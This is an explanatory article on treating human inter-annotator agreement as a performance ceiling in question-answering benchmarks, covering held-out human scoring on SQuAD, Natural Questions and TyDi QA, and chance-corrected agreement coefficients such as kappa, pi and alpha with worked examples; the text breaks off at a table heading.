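# Human inter-annotator agreement as a ceiling for scoring free-text answers in question-answering benchmarks

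## What a human ceiling is and where the idea came from

Question-answering benchmarks use questions with known answers to measure how well computer programs answer questions. Many also report a figure for human agreement, such as how closely different people's answers match or how often two people give the same grade to the same answer. This figure becomes a human ceiling when researchers treat it as the best result a program could reach. The idea took shape in the 1990s in research on word meanings, and papers from 2026 still rely on it.

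People help score free-text answers because a correct answer can be worded in several ways. *Evaluation of NLP Systems* (Resnik and Lin, 2010), a chapter on testing language software, uses the example "Who was the first person to reach the South Pole?" One person might write "Roald Amundsen", another "Amundsen", and a third a full sentence with the explorer's nationality and the date. All three would be correct, but a program that compares the answers letter by letter would find no match.

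Some differences are about more than wording. The obvious answer to "Where is the Taj Mahal?" is Agra in India, but another is Atlantic City in New Jersey, for the casino of the same name. According to Resnik and Lin, the casino caused quite a debate at the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), the yearly evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. The organisers settled it, "somewhat arbitrarily", by telling assessors to assume that such questions refer to the most famous entity with that name, a ruling that determined which answers counted as correct.

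A complete list of acceptable answers would make such rulings unnecessary, but nobody can write one for an open question. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) argue this for computer-generated language in general in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*. People can express the same thing in so many ways that a very good sentence may differ from every sentence on the list and so score badly. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as right, either beforehand by choosing which answers to store or afterwards by reading what the systems produced, and people do not always agree.

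### The parts of a benchmark

In a free-text benchmark, the system being tested answers each question with a string of words rather than choosing from a list of options. Annotators (the people who write, mark or grade answers) supply one or more reference answers for each question. A grader scores each of the system's answers, usually by comparing it with the reference answers, and the system's overall score is the average over all questions.

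The grader can be a person, as at TREC, where assessors read every response and labelled it correct, inexact, unsupported or incorrect. "Hernando de Soto" is the right answer to a question about which Spanish explorer discovered the Mississippi, but assessors labelled it unsupported if the system had taken it from a document that says only that he died while searching for gold along the river.

Human grading is slow, so researchers more often use an automatic grader, such as string matching or a language model. Between the yearly TREC rounds, developers used text patterns that approximated the assessors' decisions. Resnik and Lin found these patterns too strict, because nobody could foresee every way of writing a number or a date, but also too lenient, because a response could contain the right words by accident.

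Exact match and token F1 are two simple automatic measures. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, used both for a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, in which every answer is a stretch of text from the article. Both measures ignore punctuation and the words *a*, *an* and *the*. Exact match is the share of answers that are then identical to some reference answer. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall (R), the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

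F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a typical mismatch between two human answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the shorter phrase is the reference answer and the longer one is being graded. Without "the", the longer phrase has four words, two of which are in the reference answer, so P = 2/4 = 0.5. Both words of the reference answer are in the longer phrase, so R = 2/2 = 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. These scores depend in part on which answers the annotators happened to supply. If the benchmark's builders had stored both phrases as reference answers, the longer one would have scored 1 on both measures, because the grader keeps the best match.

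### Two ceilings with one name

Both annotators in the monsoon example had understood the passage, and most people asked to grade their answers would probably accept both, even though the answers differ. People use the term "human agreement" for two separate quantities, agreement between answers and agreement between grades.

Answer agreement is how closely different people's answers to the same question match. Researchers measure it by scoring one person's answer as if a system had produced it, which yields a human score. On SQuAD's test questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues obtained a human score of 86.8% F1, against 51.0% for their own program. The human score can be compared with the scores of question-answering systems because the person and the system did the same task.

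Grading agreement is how often different people give the same grade to the same answer, and it should be considered alongside the performance of automatic graders. People can disagree even about short factual answers. After the first large-scale evaluation of question answering, at TREC, Voorhees and Tice reported in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* that assessors had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered the question. More recently, *SCORE* (2026) presented a method for grading free-text answers without reference answers. Two annotators graded the answers to 50 questions, and they differed on whether to give credit for detail about any natural hazard in the answer or only the hazard in the question. The developers judged their automatic graders, GPT and Qwen models, to be reasonable substitutes for people because the models matched human labels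 at least as well as the annotators matched each other.

Confusing agreement on answers with agreement on grades is misleading, because people can word their answers very differently and still agree on nearly every grade. Low agreement on answers therefore doesn't show how well a grader should perform.

### A limit on measurement

Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) gave an early statement of the ceiling idea in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. They had two programs that decided which meaning a word has in a given passage, for instance whether *sentence* means a punishment or a grammatical unit. They thought the programs were remarkably good but had no convincing way to show it. Published results were little help. Several programs scored about 70% on the word *interest*, but researchers could not agree whether it was an easy word or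 a hard one.

They estimated a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, they used a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent meaning. It averaged 75% on a random sample of ambiguous words. For the ceiling, they used the rate at which human judges agree, assuming that unreliable judgments are the main limit on measuring performance. If the judgments are inconsistent, the evaluation cannot distinguish a good program from a slightly better one.

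The psychologist Julia Jorgensen had asked nine people to sort sentences containing twelve common nouns by meaning. Gale and colleagues calculated from her data that the sorters agreed 68% of the time, and this was their first estimate of the ceiling. It was lower than the floor set by the straw man, so it would have been hard to show that any program beat that baseline.

Gale and colleagues therefore asked five judges (themselves and two others) only whether a word had the same meaning in both lines of a pair, using 82 pairs picked at random from an encyclopedia. Agreement rose to 96.8%, which restored what they called "dynamic range", the gap between floor and ceiling in which an evaluation can distinguish between systems.

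The 96.8% figure is somewhat inflated, because it is the average rate at which each judge agreed with the panel's majority, and each judge's own vote counted toward that majority. The 75% floor comes from the older task of naming the meaning, not from the yes-or-no task, so the two ends of the range are not quite comparable. Still, the ceiling depends on the experiment. Different instructions and materials moved it by almost thirty points without any change to the programs.

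The paper's closing remark about part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) makes the original meaning even clearer. The straw man scored about 90% on this task, human agreement was about 95%, and most tagging programs were already close to the upper figure. Gale and colleagues took this as a sign that experimenters should refine their test conditions to regain some range, not that tagging programs could get no better.

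### From the instrument to the system

Resnik and Lin repeat the measurement version almost word for word, writing that human agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". They ask whether anyone could expect a program to agree with human word-sense labels 95% of the time when the human labellers agree with each other only 75% of the time. By the end of the paragraph, they instead call human agreement "the upper bound on automatic performance in annotation tasks". They caution that annotators must work independently, since a person who reviews a colleague's choice tends to give it the benefit of the doubt. They also note that some agreement happens by chance, which is why researchers often correct for it with coefficients such as Cohen's kappa.

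The two versions are easy to confuse because both show the human figure as a line near the top of the chart. In the measurement version, the test becomes unreliable somewhere near that line, whereas in the system version no program can score above it. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, describe the mechanism behind the measurement version in document search, where assessors decide which documents are relevant to a request. Near the top of the scale, scores largely reflect whether a method reproduces the assessors' mistakes. No method can reproduce random mistakes, and only a method with similar flaws can reproduce systematic ones. A method can therefore lose points for being right where the assessor was wrong.

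Document search had a similar ceiling. Ellen Voorhees of NIST wrote in 2000 that finding 65% of the relevant documents, when 65% of the retrieved documents are relevant, was a "practical upper bound on retrieval performance", because human assessors agree at about that level. An undated NIST slide, *What is going on here?*, attributes a "ceiling effect" to inconsistent judgments and cites the same two figures. Cormack and Grossman quote Voorhees's sentence and dispute it, pointing to search methods that had apparently done better.

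In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen tried to find the origin of the claim that human agreement limits how well a machine can perform. They list six published statements of it. Those from Gale and colleagues and from Resnik and Lin are about the ability to measure performance. Others are about the systems themselves. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim, for example, wrote that average agreement "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Boguslav and Cohen treat all six as one assumption, which hides this difference in meaning. Neither they nor a professional literature service found a source that establishes the claim, and none of the papers that assert it cites one. They also found 20 systems that had scored above human agreement. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) derives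 an attainable ceiling for essay grading that is higher than the human figure.

The system version is still in everyday use. In his lecture slides, Ivan Titov tells language processing students at the University of Edinburgh that they can think of the agreement rate on a dataset as an "upper bound (human ceiling)" on a system's accuracy on that dataset. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies the idea to a model that writes grading criteria for long research reports. Experts who compared pairs of reports agreed on the better one 71.4% of the time, and the researchers call this figure a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on those labels. Their own model reached 65.68%, and they conclude from the small gap that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous cases rather than the model's limits. That conclusion depends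 on the system version being true. If a model could predict the labels better than one expert predicts another's, the model's limits might account for more of the errors.

### Why researchers use it anyway

A human ceiling is appealing partly because it takes little extra work to obtain. Amidei and colleagues note that researchers already measure agreement to check how reliable their data are, spot poor annotations and find weak places in the instructions. SQuAD includes at least two additional answers for every development and test question, collected partly to estimate human performance and partly to make the scoring more robust.

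The human score also helps readers interpret other scores. An F1 of 51.0% means little by itself, but on SQuAD's test questions a simple word-matching program scored 20.0% and people scored 86.8%, so 51.0% is a little under halfway between the two. This comparison is useful even if readers doubt that 86.8% is a true maximum.

Researchers also use the same comparison to judge how much systems can still improve. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the gap between the model and human scores as a sign of "plenty of room for advancement". They were proved right before they had finished their paper, when a neural network by Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang reached 70.3% on a slightly revised version of the benchmark, which cut the gap from about 36 points to about 17.

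Systems may eventually score close to the human ceiling, which can show that a dataset is no longer able to measure improvement. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, checked for this in a 2019 TREC search collection that other researchers had probably used hundreds of times. They had academics who work on search make new judgments of its documents, then scored these annotators as if they were search engines. They estimated a reasonable upper bound of about 0.81 on nDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten results are ordered and has a maximum of 1. The leading systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80.

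Parry and colleagues knew of no system above 0.81 and suggest that a higher result might only mean a system had adapted to the original assessors' opinions. Their re-judging gave this concern some support. The overall ranking of systems stayed stable, but some models did substantially worse under the new judgments, and the largest changes were among closed commercial language models and systems trained to imitate them.

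## Scoring people's answers against other people's answers

A human score depends heavily on whose answer researchers grade and which other answers they compare it with. In *Natural Questions*, a paper on a benchmark of real Google searches, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues found that the human score for short answers was 18 points higher when they graded the pooled choice of twenty annotators instead of a single annotator's answer.

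### Holding out one answer

In the usual procedure, several people answer the same question independently. Researchers hold out one answer and use the others as references. They score the held-out answer against each reference, keep the highest score, and average these scores over all the questions.

A useful example comes from d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues (2020), in *FQuAD*, who built a French benchmark on the model of SQuAD. One possible question is when Napoleon was crowned, and they would accept "mai 1804", "en mai 1804" or just "1804". (Napoleon became emperor that May and held the coronation in December, but the example is about wording.)

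Suppose three annotators answered "1804", "mai 1804" and "en mai 1804". FQuAD's text clean-up removes French articles such as *le* and *une* but not the preposition *en*, so the three answers still differ. Exact match is therefore 0 whichever answer the researchers hold out. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. When "1804" is held out, it scores 0.67 against "mai 1804" and 0.5 against "en mai 1804", and the higher score counts. The two longer answers score 0.8 against each other, so each gets 0.8 when held out.

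For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues always held out the second person's answer. On the Napoleon question, the score would be 0.67 or 0.8 depending on which answer came second. These differences partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but the method still ignores most of the possible comparisons.

For FQuAD, d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues instead held out each of the three answers in turn and averaged the three scores, which would give 0.76 for the Napoleon example. On the test questions of FQuAD 1.1, the larger of its two versions, humans scored 75.9% exact match and 91.2% F1. Rotating the held-out answer makes the estimate steadier, but a third of the human predictions then come from the people who wrote the questions.

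TyDi QA, a benchmark in eleven languages, also has three annotations for each test question. Its developers scored one annotation against the other two and used bootstrap resampling (repeated random sampling from the data) to cover all possible combinations. The human score was 70.1% F1 on minimal answers (the shortest stretch of text that answers the question, or a yes or no), averaged over the ten languages other than English. The developers call this a "lesser" estimate of human performance, because a person loses points whenever the annotators disagree, even if all their answers are correct.

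### Two human scores for SQuAD

The original SQuAD task has two different sets of published human scores. The 2016 paper reports 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test questions. Stanford's official leaderboard lists 82.3% and 91.2% and cites the same paper.

The two pairs belong to different versions of the benchmark. The paper's experiments all used version 1.0, and the leaderboard covers version 1.1. It is unclear what raised the human score by more than four points. The questions don't seem to have become much easier for programs, since Rajpurkar and colleagues mention that Wang and Jiang's neural network did about equally well on both versions.

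Mixing up the versions can reverse a comparison. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports an exact match of 78.6% on SQuAD 1.1 for a program called DocQA + ELMo. That is 3.7 points below the human score for the same version, but anyone using the human score from the 2016 paper would think the program had outscored people.

### Letting several people vote

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. Systems have to recognise these questions and abstain. To measure human performance, the researchers hired additional crowdworkers, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer as the human prediction. They broke ties in favour of answering over abstaining, and of shorter answers over longer ones. The human score on the test questions was 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1.

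Voting removes many individual mistakes. If five workers each answered 80% of questions correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018) therefore concluded that the older score, based on one person, probably underestimates human accuracy. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) came to the same conclusion about SQuAD 1.1.

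Human exact match rose from 82.3% on the original SQuAD to 86.9% on SQuAD 2.0, while F1 fell from 91.2% to 89.5%. These changes don't show how much voting helped, because the task changed too. Almost half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions have no answer. On these, a person or program gets full credit for abstaining and none otherwise, so partial credit can't raise F1 above exact match. A program that always abstains scores 48.9% F1, a much higher baseline than on the original task.

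Workers also had more time for SQuAD 2.0, about a minute per question at $10.50 an hour. The SQuAD 1.1 instructions recommended answering five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, at $9 an hour. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may have reduced human scores on several benchmarks, including SQuAD. Nobody has separated the effects of pay, time and voting on the two human scores, so each score measures how people performed under particular working conditions.

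### Right answers that do not match

Even careful people lose points when they choose different words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 annotators mark a short answer on a Wikipedia page to the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Fourteen marked all or part of the phrase "to the lungs". Six of these marked the whole phrase, four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs".

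All fourteen answers mean the same thing. SQuAD's clean-up would drop "the", leaving six copies of "to lungs" and eight of "lungs". The fourteen answers form 91 pairs, of which 15 match on "to lungs" and 28 match on "lungs", so exact agreement is 43 out of 91, or 47%. Token F1 is 0.67 for each of the other 48 pairs, which brings the average F1 over all pairs to 0.82.

Six other annotators wanted a more precise answer. One phrase named the valve the blood passes through and ended "into the left and right main pulmonary arteries (one for each lung)". It scores 0 against "to the lungs" on both measures because it contains "lung" but not "lungs". The last five annotators decided that the page had no adequate short answer.

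A vote would not clearly settle the wording either. "To the lungs" would win with six votes if the researchers counted the phrases as the annotators marked them, but "lungs" would win with eight if they dropped the articles first.

SQuAD's averages show the same problem. On the development questions, the human score was 95.4% F1 when the answer was a person's name and 93.9% when it was a date, but only 82.4% when it was a verb phrase. A name has a clear beginning and end, but a verb phrase can often include a few more words without changing the answer. Some of the disagreement, however, is about the answer itself. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 examples by hand and, in 6.1% of them, disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer or found that the question had no single answer.

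### The effect of more references

Adding references gives an answer more chances to match. If each reference matches with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* references matches is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.6, two references give 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and three give 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. The fourteen lung answers show the same effect. The last column of this table gives the chance that a randomly held-out answer exactly matches at least one of the references drawn from the other thirteen.

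| Number of references | Each matches with probability 0.6 | The fourteen lung answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 47% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 88% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 95% |

Holding out an answer removes a reference, so when a question has three answers, the person's answer is scored against only two references while a program's is scored against all three. In the calculation above, a program exactly as good as the person would appear almost ten points better.

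The Napoleon question is an extreme example of this. A program that answers "mai 1804" gets an exact match because that answer is among the references, but the annotator who wrote it gets 0 because the procedure removes that answer from the references before scoring it.

The advantage is usually smaller than ten points. The calculation assumes that all questions are equally likely to produce a match, but people agree almost completely on some questions and hardly at all on others. If every reference matched on 60% of the questions and none matched on the other 40%, the score would be 60% regardless of the number of references. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so the advantage has to be measured from the data.

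Apel, Braude and colleagues (2023) corrected for it in *MeeQA*, a benchmark of real questions that people asked in meetings. Three annotators marked the answer to each question in the transcript. The researchers say that human and model scores are not comparable when the model has an extra reference. They therefore leave out each reference in turn, which turns *n* references into *n* subsets of *n* − 1, then take the model's best match within each subset and average the results. With three references, the model is compared with two at a time, as the person is. In the example with p = 0.6, the model's expected score falls from 93.6% to 84%, the same as the human score.

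Apel and colleagues report that CoQA and QuAC, two benchmarks of conversational questions, use similar corrections. The correction needs no new answers, but it lowers the model's score, so a corrected score should not be compared with an uncorrected one from another paper.

Models still scored higher than people on MeeQA after the correction. The language model ALBERT reached 63.6% exact match and 75.9% F1 on the test questions, compared with 53.9% and 68.3% for people, so the extra reference can't have been the only reason for its lead. People were still better at recognizing when a question had gone unanswered, with 88.2% exact match on such questions compared with 80.7% for the best model.

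The number of references also complicates comparisons between benchmarks. Human F1 is 91.2% on both FQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 1.1, but human exact match is about six points lower in French. One of the two explanations d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues offer is that French answers are longer, averaging 4.24 words after clean-up against 2.72 in English. This is convincing, because they found that human exact match falls quickly in both benchmarks as answers get longer, while F1 falls much less.

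Their second explanation is that SQuAD 1.1 has 4.8 answers per question and FQuAD has three. The general point is sound, but 4.8 is the average number of answers that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang collected for their human test on SQuAD 2.0, so it doesn't show how many reference answers people were scored against on SQuAD 1.1.

### Natural Questions and the super-annotator

Natural Questions studied disagreement between annotators before settling on a way to score answers. Each annotator saw a Google query and a Wikipedia page, and looked first for a long answer, usually a paragraph, that contained all the necessary information, and then for a short answer inside it. Annotators could also decide that there was no answer. They found a long answer for only 49% of the examples and a short one for 36%.

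Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 139 examples in which an annotator had marked a long answer. Four experts, who had written the annotation guidelines, judged 59% of these answers correct and 10% wrong. They called the other 31% "correct (but debatable)", meaning that reasonable people could disagree about whether the answer was satisfactory, so an annotator would be justified in either marking it or leaving it out.

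The researchers then collected 24 more annotations for each example, making 25 in all. At least 40% of the annotators marked some long answer in 122 cases, and the experts had accepted the original answer as correct or debatable in 114 of them. Below 40%, more than a third of the original answers were wrong. The share of annotators who found an answer was thus a fairly good guide to whether the page contained one.

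Five annotations per question were affordable for the full development and test sets, and 40% of five is two. The scoring rule follows from this:

- If at least two of the five annotators gave an answer, the system must give one too, and it must be identical to an answer from at least one of the five.
- If fewer than two gave an answer, the system must return no answer.

Precision is the share of the system's answers that earn credit. Recall is the share of questions requiring an answer for which the system earns credit. F1 combines them with the same formula as token F1 but counts whole answers instead of words.

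The rule puts individual annotators at a disadvantage. Suppose 35% of all annotators would give a certain answer to a question and the other 65% would give none. The chance that at least two of five randomly chosen annotators give the answer is 57%, so always answering such questions is the better policy, even though most people would not answer. A randomly chosen annotator, who answers only 35% of the time, is right on about 48% of them.

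To see how well people could do by pooling their judgments, the researchers built what they call a super-annotator. They set aside five of the 25 annotations as references and used the other twenty to make one prediction. If fewer than eight of the twenty had given an answer, the super-annotator gave none. Otherwise it gave the most common answer. They compared it with a single annotator:

| Human prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
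|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator, long answers | 80.4% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Super-annotator, long answers | 90.0% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Single annotator, short answers | 63.4% | 52.6% | 57.5% |
| Super-annotator, short answers | 79.1% | 72.6% | 75.7% |

Recall improved more than precision in both tasks, as one would expect if individuals often leave out answers that others would mark. Pooling also helps when annotators word an answer differently or take it from different places on the page. For a question about the filament of a light bulb, for example, annotators found seven passages about tungsten, any of which could serve as the long answer. Short answers vary even more, with the most popular choice accounting for only 64% of the short answers to a question, compared with 83% of the long ones.

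The blood question shows how much a popular wording raises an annotator's chance of earning credit. If people who chose the same words marked them in the same place, an annotator who marked "lungs" would match at least one of five randomly chosen colleagues 52% of the time, and one who marked "to the lungs" would do so 73% of the time. The five who marked nothing would almost always be scored as wrong. If the six more precise phrases were also all different, the average annotator would earn credit about 34% of the time. A newcomer who gave the most popular answer, "to the lungs", would earn credit 78% of the time when scored against five of the original 25.

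The newcomer knows no more about the heart than the people who lost points. The experts' judgments suggest that acceptable answers often lose points this way. They accepted 84% of the short answers in their sample as correct or debatable, but a single annotator's short answers earned credit only 63.4% of the time. So at least roughly a fifth of short answers were acceptable to the experts but earned no credit.

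Kwiatkowski and colleagues treat the super-annotator's scores as an "effective upper bound" for a trained model. This bound leaves models much more room to improve than the single annotator's scores would. The best system they tested on long answers reached 54.8% F1 on the development questions, about 19 points below the single annotator and 32 below the super-annotator.

However, the super-annotator is better understood as a demanding but achievable target than as a strict maximum. Kwiatkowski and colleagues worked out the best policy for a simple case in which every annotator gives either the same answer or none. To get the most questions right, a system should answer whenever at least 31% of annotators would. The super-annotator answers only at 40% or more, so a system that estimated these percentages well could beat it on questions between the two thresholds.

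HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, has a human bound that may not be achievable. Its developers collected four annotations for each example, then used one as the prediction and the other three as references, choosing whichever split gave the highest score. Kwiatkowski and colleagues object that references chosen this way don't represent those that systems are scored against. On the Napoleon question, this method would always use one of the two longer answers as the prediction and report 0.8, although a person who wrote "1804" would get 0.67.

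### Any correct answer or the preferred one

The TyDi QA paper describes two ideals for what a human score should measure. The first is a fair contest, like a trivia competition, in which the score measures how often judges accept correct answers. Researchers would list every right answer, and a knowledgeable person could score close to 100%. The annotators who wrote "lungs" and those who named the pulmonary arteries would both get full credit.

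The second ideal is a game with preferred answers. It assumes that users like some correct answers better than others and that annotators tend to choose those, so the best strategy is to predict the most common choice. The super-annotator follows this strategy, and so does a model trained on many annotators' answers. A person who gives an unusual but correct answer scores poorly, which is reasonable if the aim is to give users what they want but not if the aim is to test knowledge.

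TyDi QA's developers could not afford enough annotators in eleven languages to reach either ideal, so they settled for the lesser estimate, which falls well short of the first ideal. In a sample of Finnish and Russian questions, experts judged 93% of the annotators' minimal answers to be correct. But when the developers scored annotators against one another, precision was 61.8% in Finnish and 82.0% in Russian. A correct answer could score poorly because the other annotators had chosen different text or had not found an answer.

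The human score for minimal answers also varied by language, from 53.3% F1 in Japanese to 93.3% in Telugu. The developers warn against comparing languages, because the questions, articles and annotators all differ. The Russian human score is 76.0% on the full task and 96.3% on a simplified version, in which people receive the passage that contains the answer and don't have to search a whole article or decide whether an answer exists.

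People can get better with practice at giving the kind of answer the references favor. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, doubted that SQuAD's crowdworkers were a strong human baseline, because the workers didn't know how much detail a typical SQuAD answer includes and got no feedback. So the researchers took the test themselves. Each participant first answered 500 practice questions and compared their answers with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set and about 1,000 from each of four new test sets.

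On the original SQuAD questions, the researchers scored well above the crowdworkers and about level with the best models of the time. Their scores also fell less than the models' on unfamiliar text. Compared with SQuAD, the researchers' average F1 fell by 0.1 points on *New York Times* articles, 2.9 on Reddit posts and 3.0 on Amazon reviews, while the models lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points.

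Practice may not explain all of the improvement over the crowdworkers, because the participants were also graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with a professional interest in the task. But they used the same interface and procedure as the crowdworkers, so the crowdworkers' score was not a limit on human performance. Outside participants' answers are also not among the references, so researchers can score them against the full set, as they do a model's.

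## Measuring how far graders agree about the same answers

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two graders give the same grade. This can be misleading, because two people who mark nearly everything correct will agree most of the time even if they barely read the answers. Several coefficients correct for this chance agreement, but they make it harder to compare human ceilings.

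### The grading task

A grader usually sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and either marks the candidate correct or incorrect or rates it on a scale. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) graded free-text answers to questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, partly to test language models as graders. Two of the researchers rated from 1 to 5 whether each answer matched the reference, counting 4 or 5 as correct and 1 or 2 as incorrect. An answer could say more than the reference but had to cover everything in it, and a number had to be within 1% of the reference value.

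Even with web search and calculators, each grader spent about a minute on an MMLU-Pro question, which had one answer to grade, and about five minutes on a GPQA-Diamond question, which had four.

The graders also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and whether it had only one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues kept the questions that both graders thought met both criteria, which left 493 of 800 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond. Far fewer questions about law, psychology and history remained. Their reported agreement is therefore for questions that are relatively easy to grade, and it would probably be lower on a benchmark that kept the others.

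### Correcting for chance

Chandak and colleagues describe two ways percent agreement can overstate a grader's ability. If 70% of the answers are correct, a grader who marks everything correct will agree with a perfect grader 70% of the time. A grader who can judge only 60% of the answers, and tosses a coin for the rest, will reach 80%.

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both correct for chance with the same formula:

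coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers and agree on 90 of them:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 85 | 5 |
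| Grader A: incorrect | 5 | 5 |

Each grader marks 90% of the answers correct. If they graded at random at that rate, both would mark an answer correct 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and incorrect 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa and pi differ in what they assume about chance, as Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) explain in *The Kappa Statistic*. Kappa uses each grader's own rate, while pi assumes that both graders share one rate and estimates it from their pooled grades. If grader A marks a share *a* of the answers correct, grader B marks a share *b*, and *m* is the average of the two, then:

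- Cohen's kappa: Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)
- Scott's pi: Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)²

The two coefficients are equal in the example above because both graders are equally strict. Now suppose that grader A accepted all ten disputed answers and grader B rejected them, so that A marked 95 answers correct and B only 85. The average share marked correct is still 90%, so pi stays at 0.44. But kappa's expected agreement falls to 0.815, which raises kappa to 0.46 even though the graders' standards are now further apart.

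Researchers disagree about which coefficient is better. Di Eugenio and Glass prefer kappa when the same few people label everything, because people rarely use each label as often as one another do, and these differences can help researchers improve the instructions. They recommend reporting pi too, because of the paradox just described. Chandak and colleagues use pi to compare automatic graders with people, so that a program cannot score higher by being stricter or more lenient than the people are. When 70% of the answers are correct, the grader who marks everything correct gets a kappa of 0 and a pi of −0.18. Pi therefore seems the safer choice for a ceiling on automatic graders, as long as researchers use it for both the human and the automatic figures.

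The third common coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected by chance. With two graders and only two possible grades, alpha is almost the same as pi. They differ slightly because the chance calculation for alpha assumes that two grades are drawn from the pool without putting the first one back. In the example, the pool has 180 "correct" grades and 20 "incorrect" ones, alpha is 0.447, and pi is 0.444.

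Alpha is more flexible than the basic versions of kappa and pi. It works with any number of graders, even if some skipped answers, and it can count some disagreements as more serious than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, basic kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as just as far apart as ratings of 1 and 5, while alpha can use the actual distance between them. When graders compare two answers, alpha can also place a tie halfway between preferring one and preferring the other.

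### Why human ceilings from different datasets are hard to compare

Suppose the two graders had again agreed on 90 of the 100 answers, but those 90 were split evenly between correct and incorrect. If each grader had marked half of all the answers correct, Pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.44. Di Eugenio and Glass give a more extreme case, in which two people agree on one label 90 times, never agree on the other, and disagree ten times. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa is about −0.05.

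*Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* gives an example from reviewers who checked health websites against quality criteria. On one criterion they agreed 79.6% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was −0.113. The researchers attribute the negative kappa to the reviewers having used one label much more often than the other.

Changes in the answers can therefore move kappa even if the graders stay equally careful. Suppose two graders each misgrade 5% of the answers, independently of each other and regardless of whether the answer is right. They will agree 90.5% of the time on any dataset, but their kappa depends on how many of the answers are correct:

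| Share of answers that are correct | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 |

A kappa of 0.81 on one benchmark and 0.45 on another doesn't show that people grade the first more reliably, because the systems that answered its questions may have been worse. On a single benchmark, the human ceiling would fall as systems improved, even if the same people graded with the same care. A fair comparison between a human and an automatic grader needs both figures to come from the same answers.

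Small changes in how often graders assign each grade also affect kappa more when one grade is very common. Boguslav and Cohen warn that kappa becomes extremely sensitive to the estimate of chance agreement (Pₑ) once Pₑ exceeds about 0.5. With 90% raw agreement, raising Pₑ from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers kappa from 0.80 to 0.78, but raising it from 0.82 to 0.87 lowers kappa from 0.44 to 0.23. They add that researchers rarely say how they estimated chance agreement, so readers often can't tell what a published kappa reflects.

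Still, a low kappa can be informative. In the first example, at least one grader marked 15 answers incorrect, but both graders did so for only five. This is a problem for anyone relying on the graders to catch wrong answers, and the 90% agreement figure doesn't show it. Di Eugenio and Glass would like to call the agreement in their extreme case substantial as well, which seems too generous when the two people never agreed on the rarer label.

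They recommend reporting kappa, pi and 2Pₒ − 1. The last removes the effect of unequal label rates and equals 0.80 whenever raw agreement (Pₒ) is 90%. Publishing the four counts in the grading table would be even more useful, because readers could calculate all these coefficients from them.

### Kappa beside F1 or a correlation

The same set of grades can produce very different numbers. In the example where grader A accepted all ten disputed answers, treating B's grades as the truth gives these results:

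| Measure | Value |
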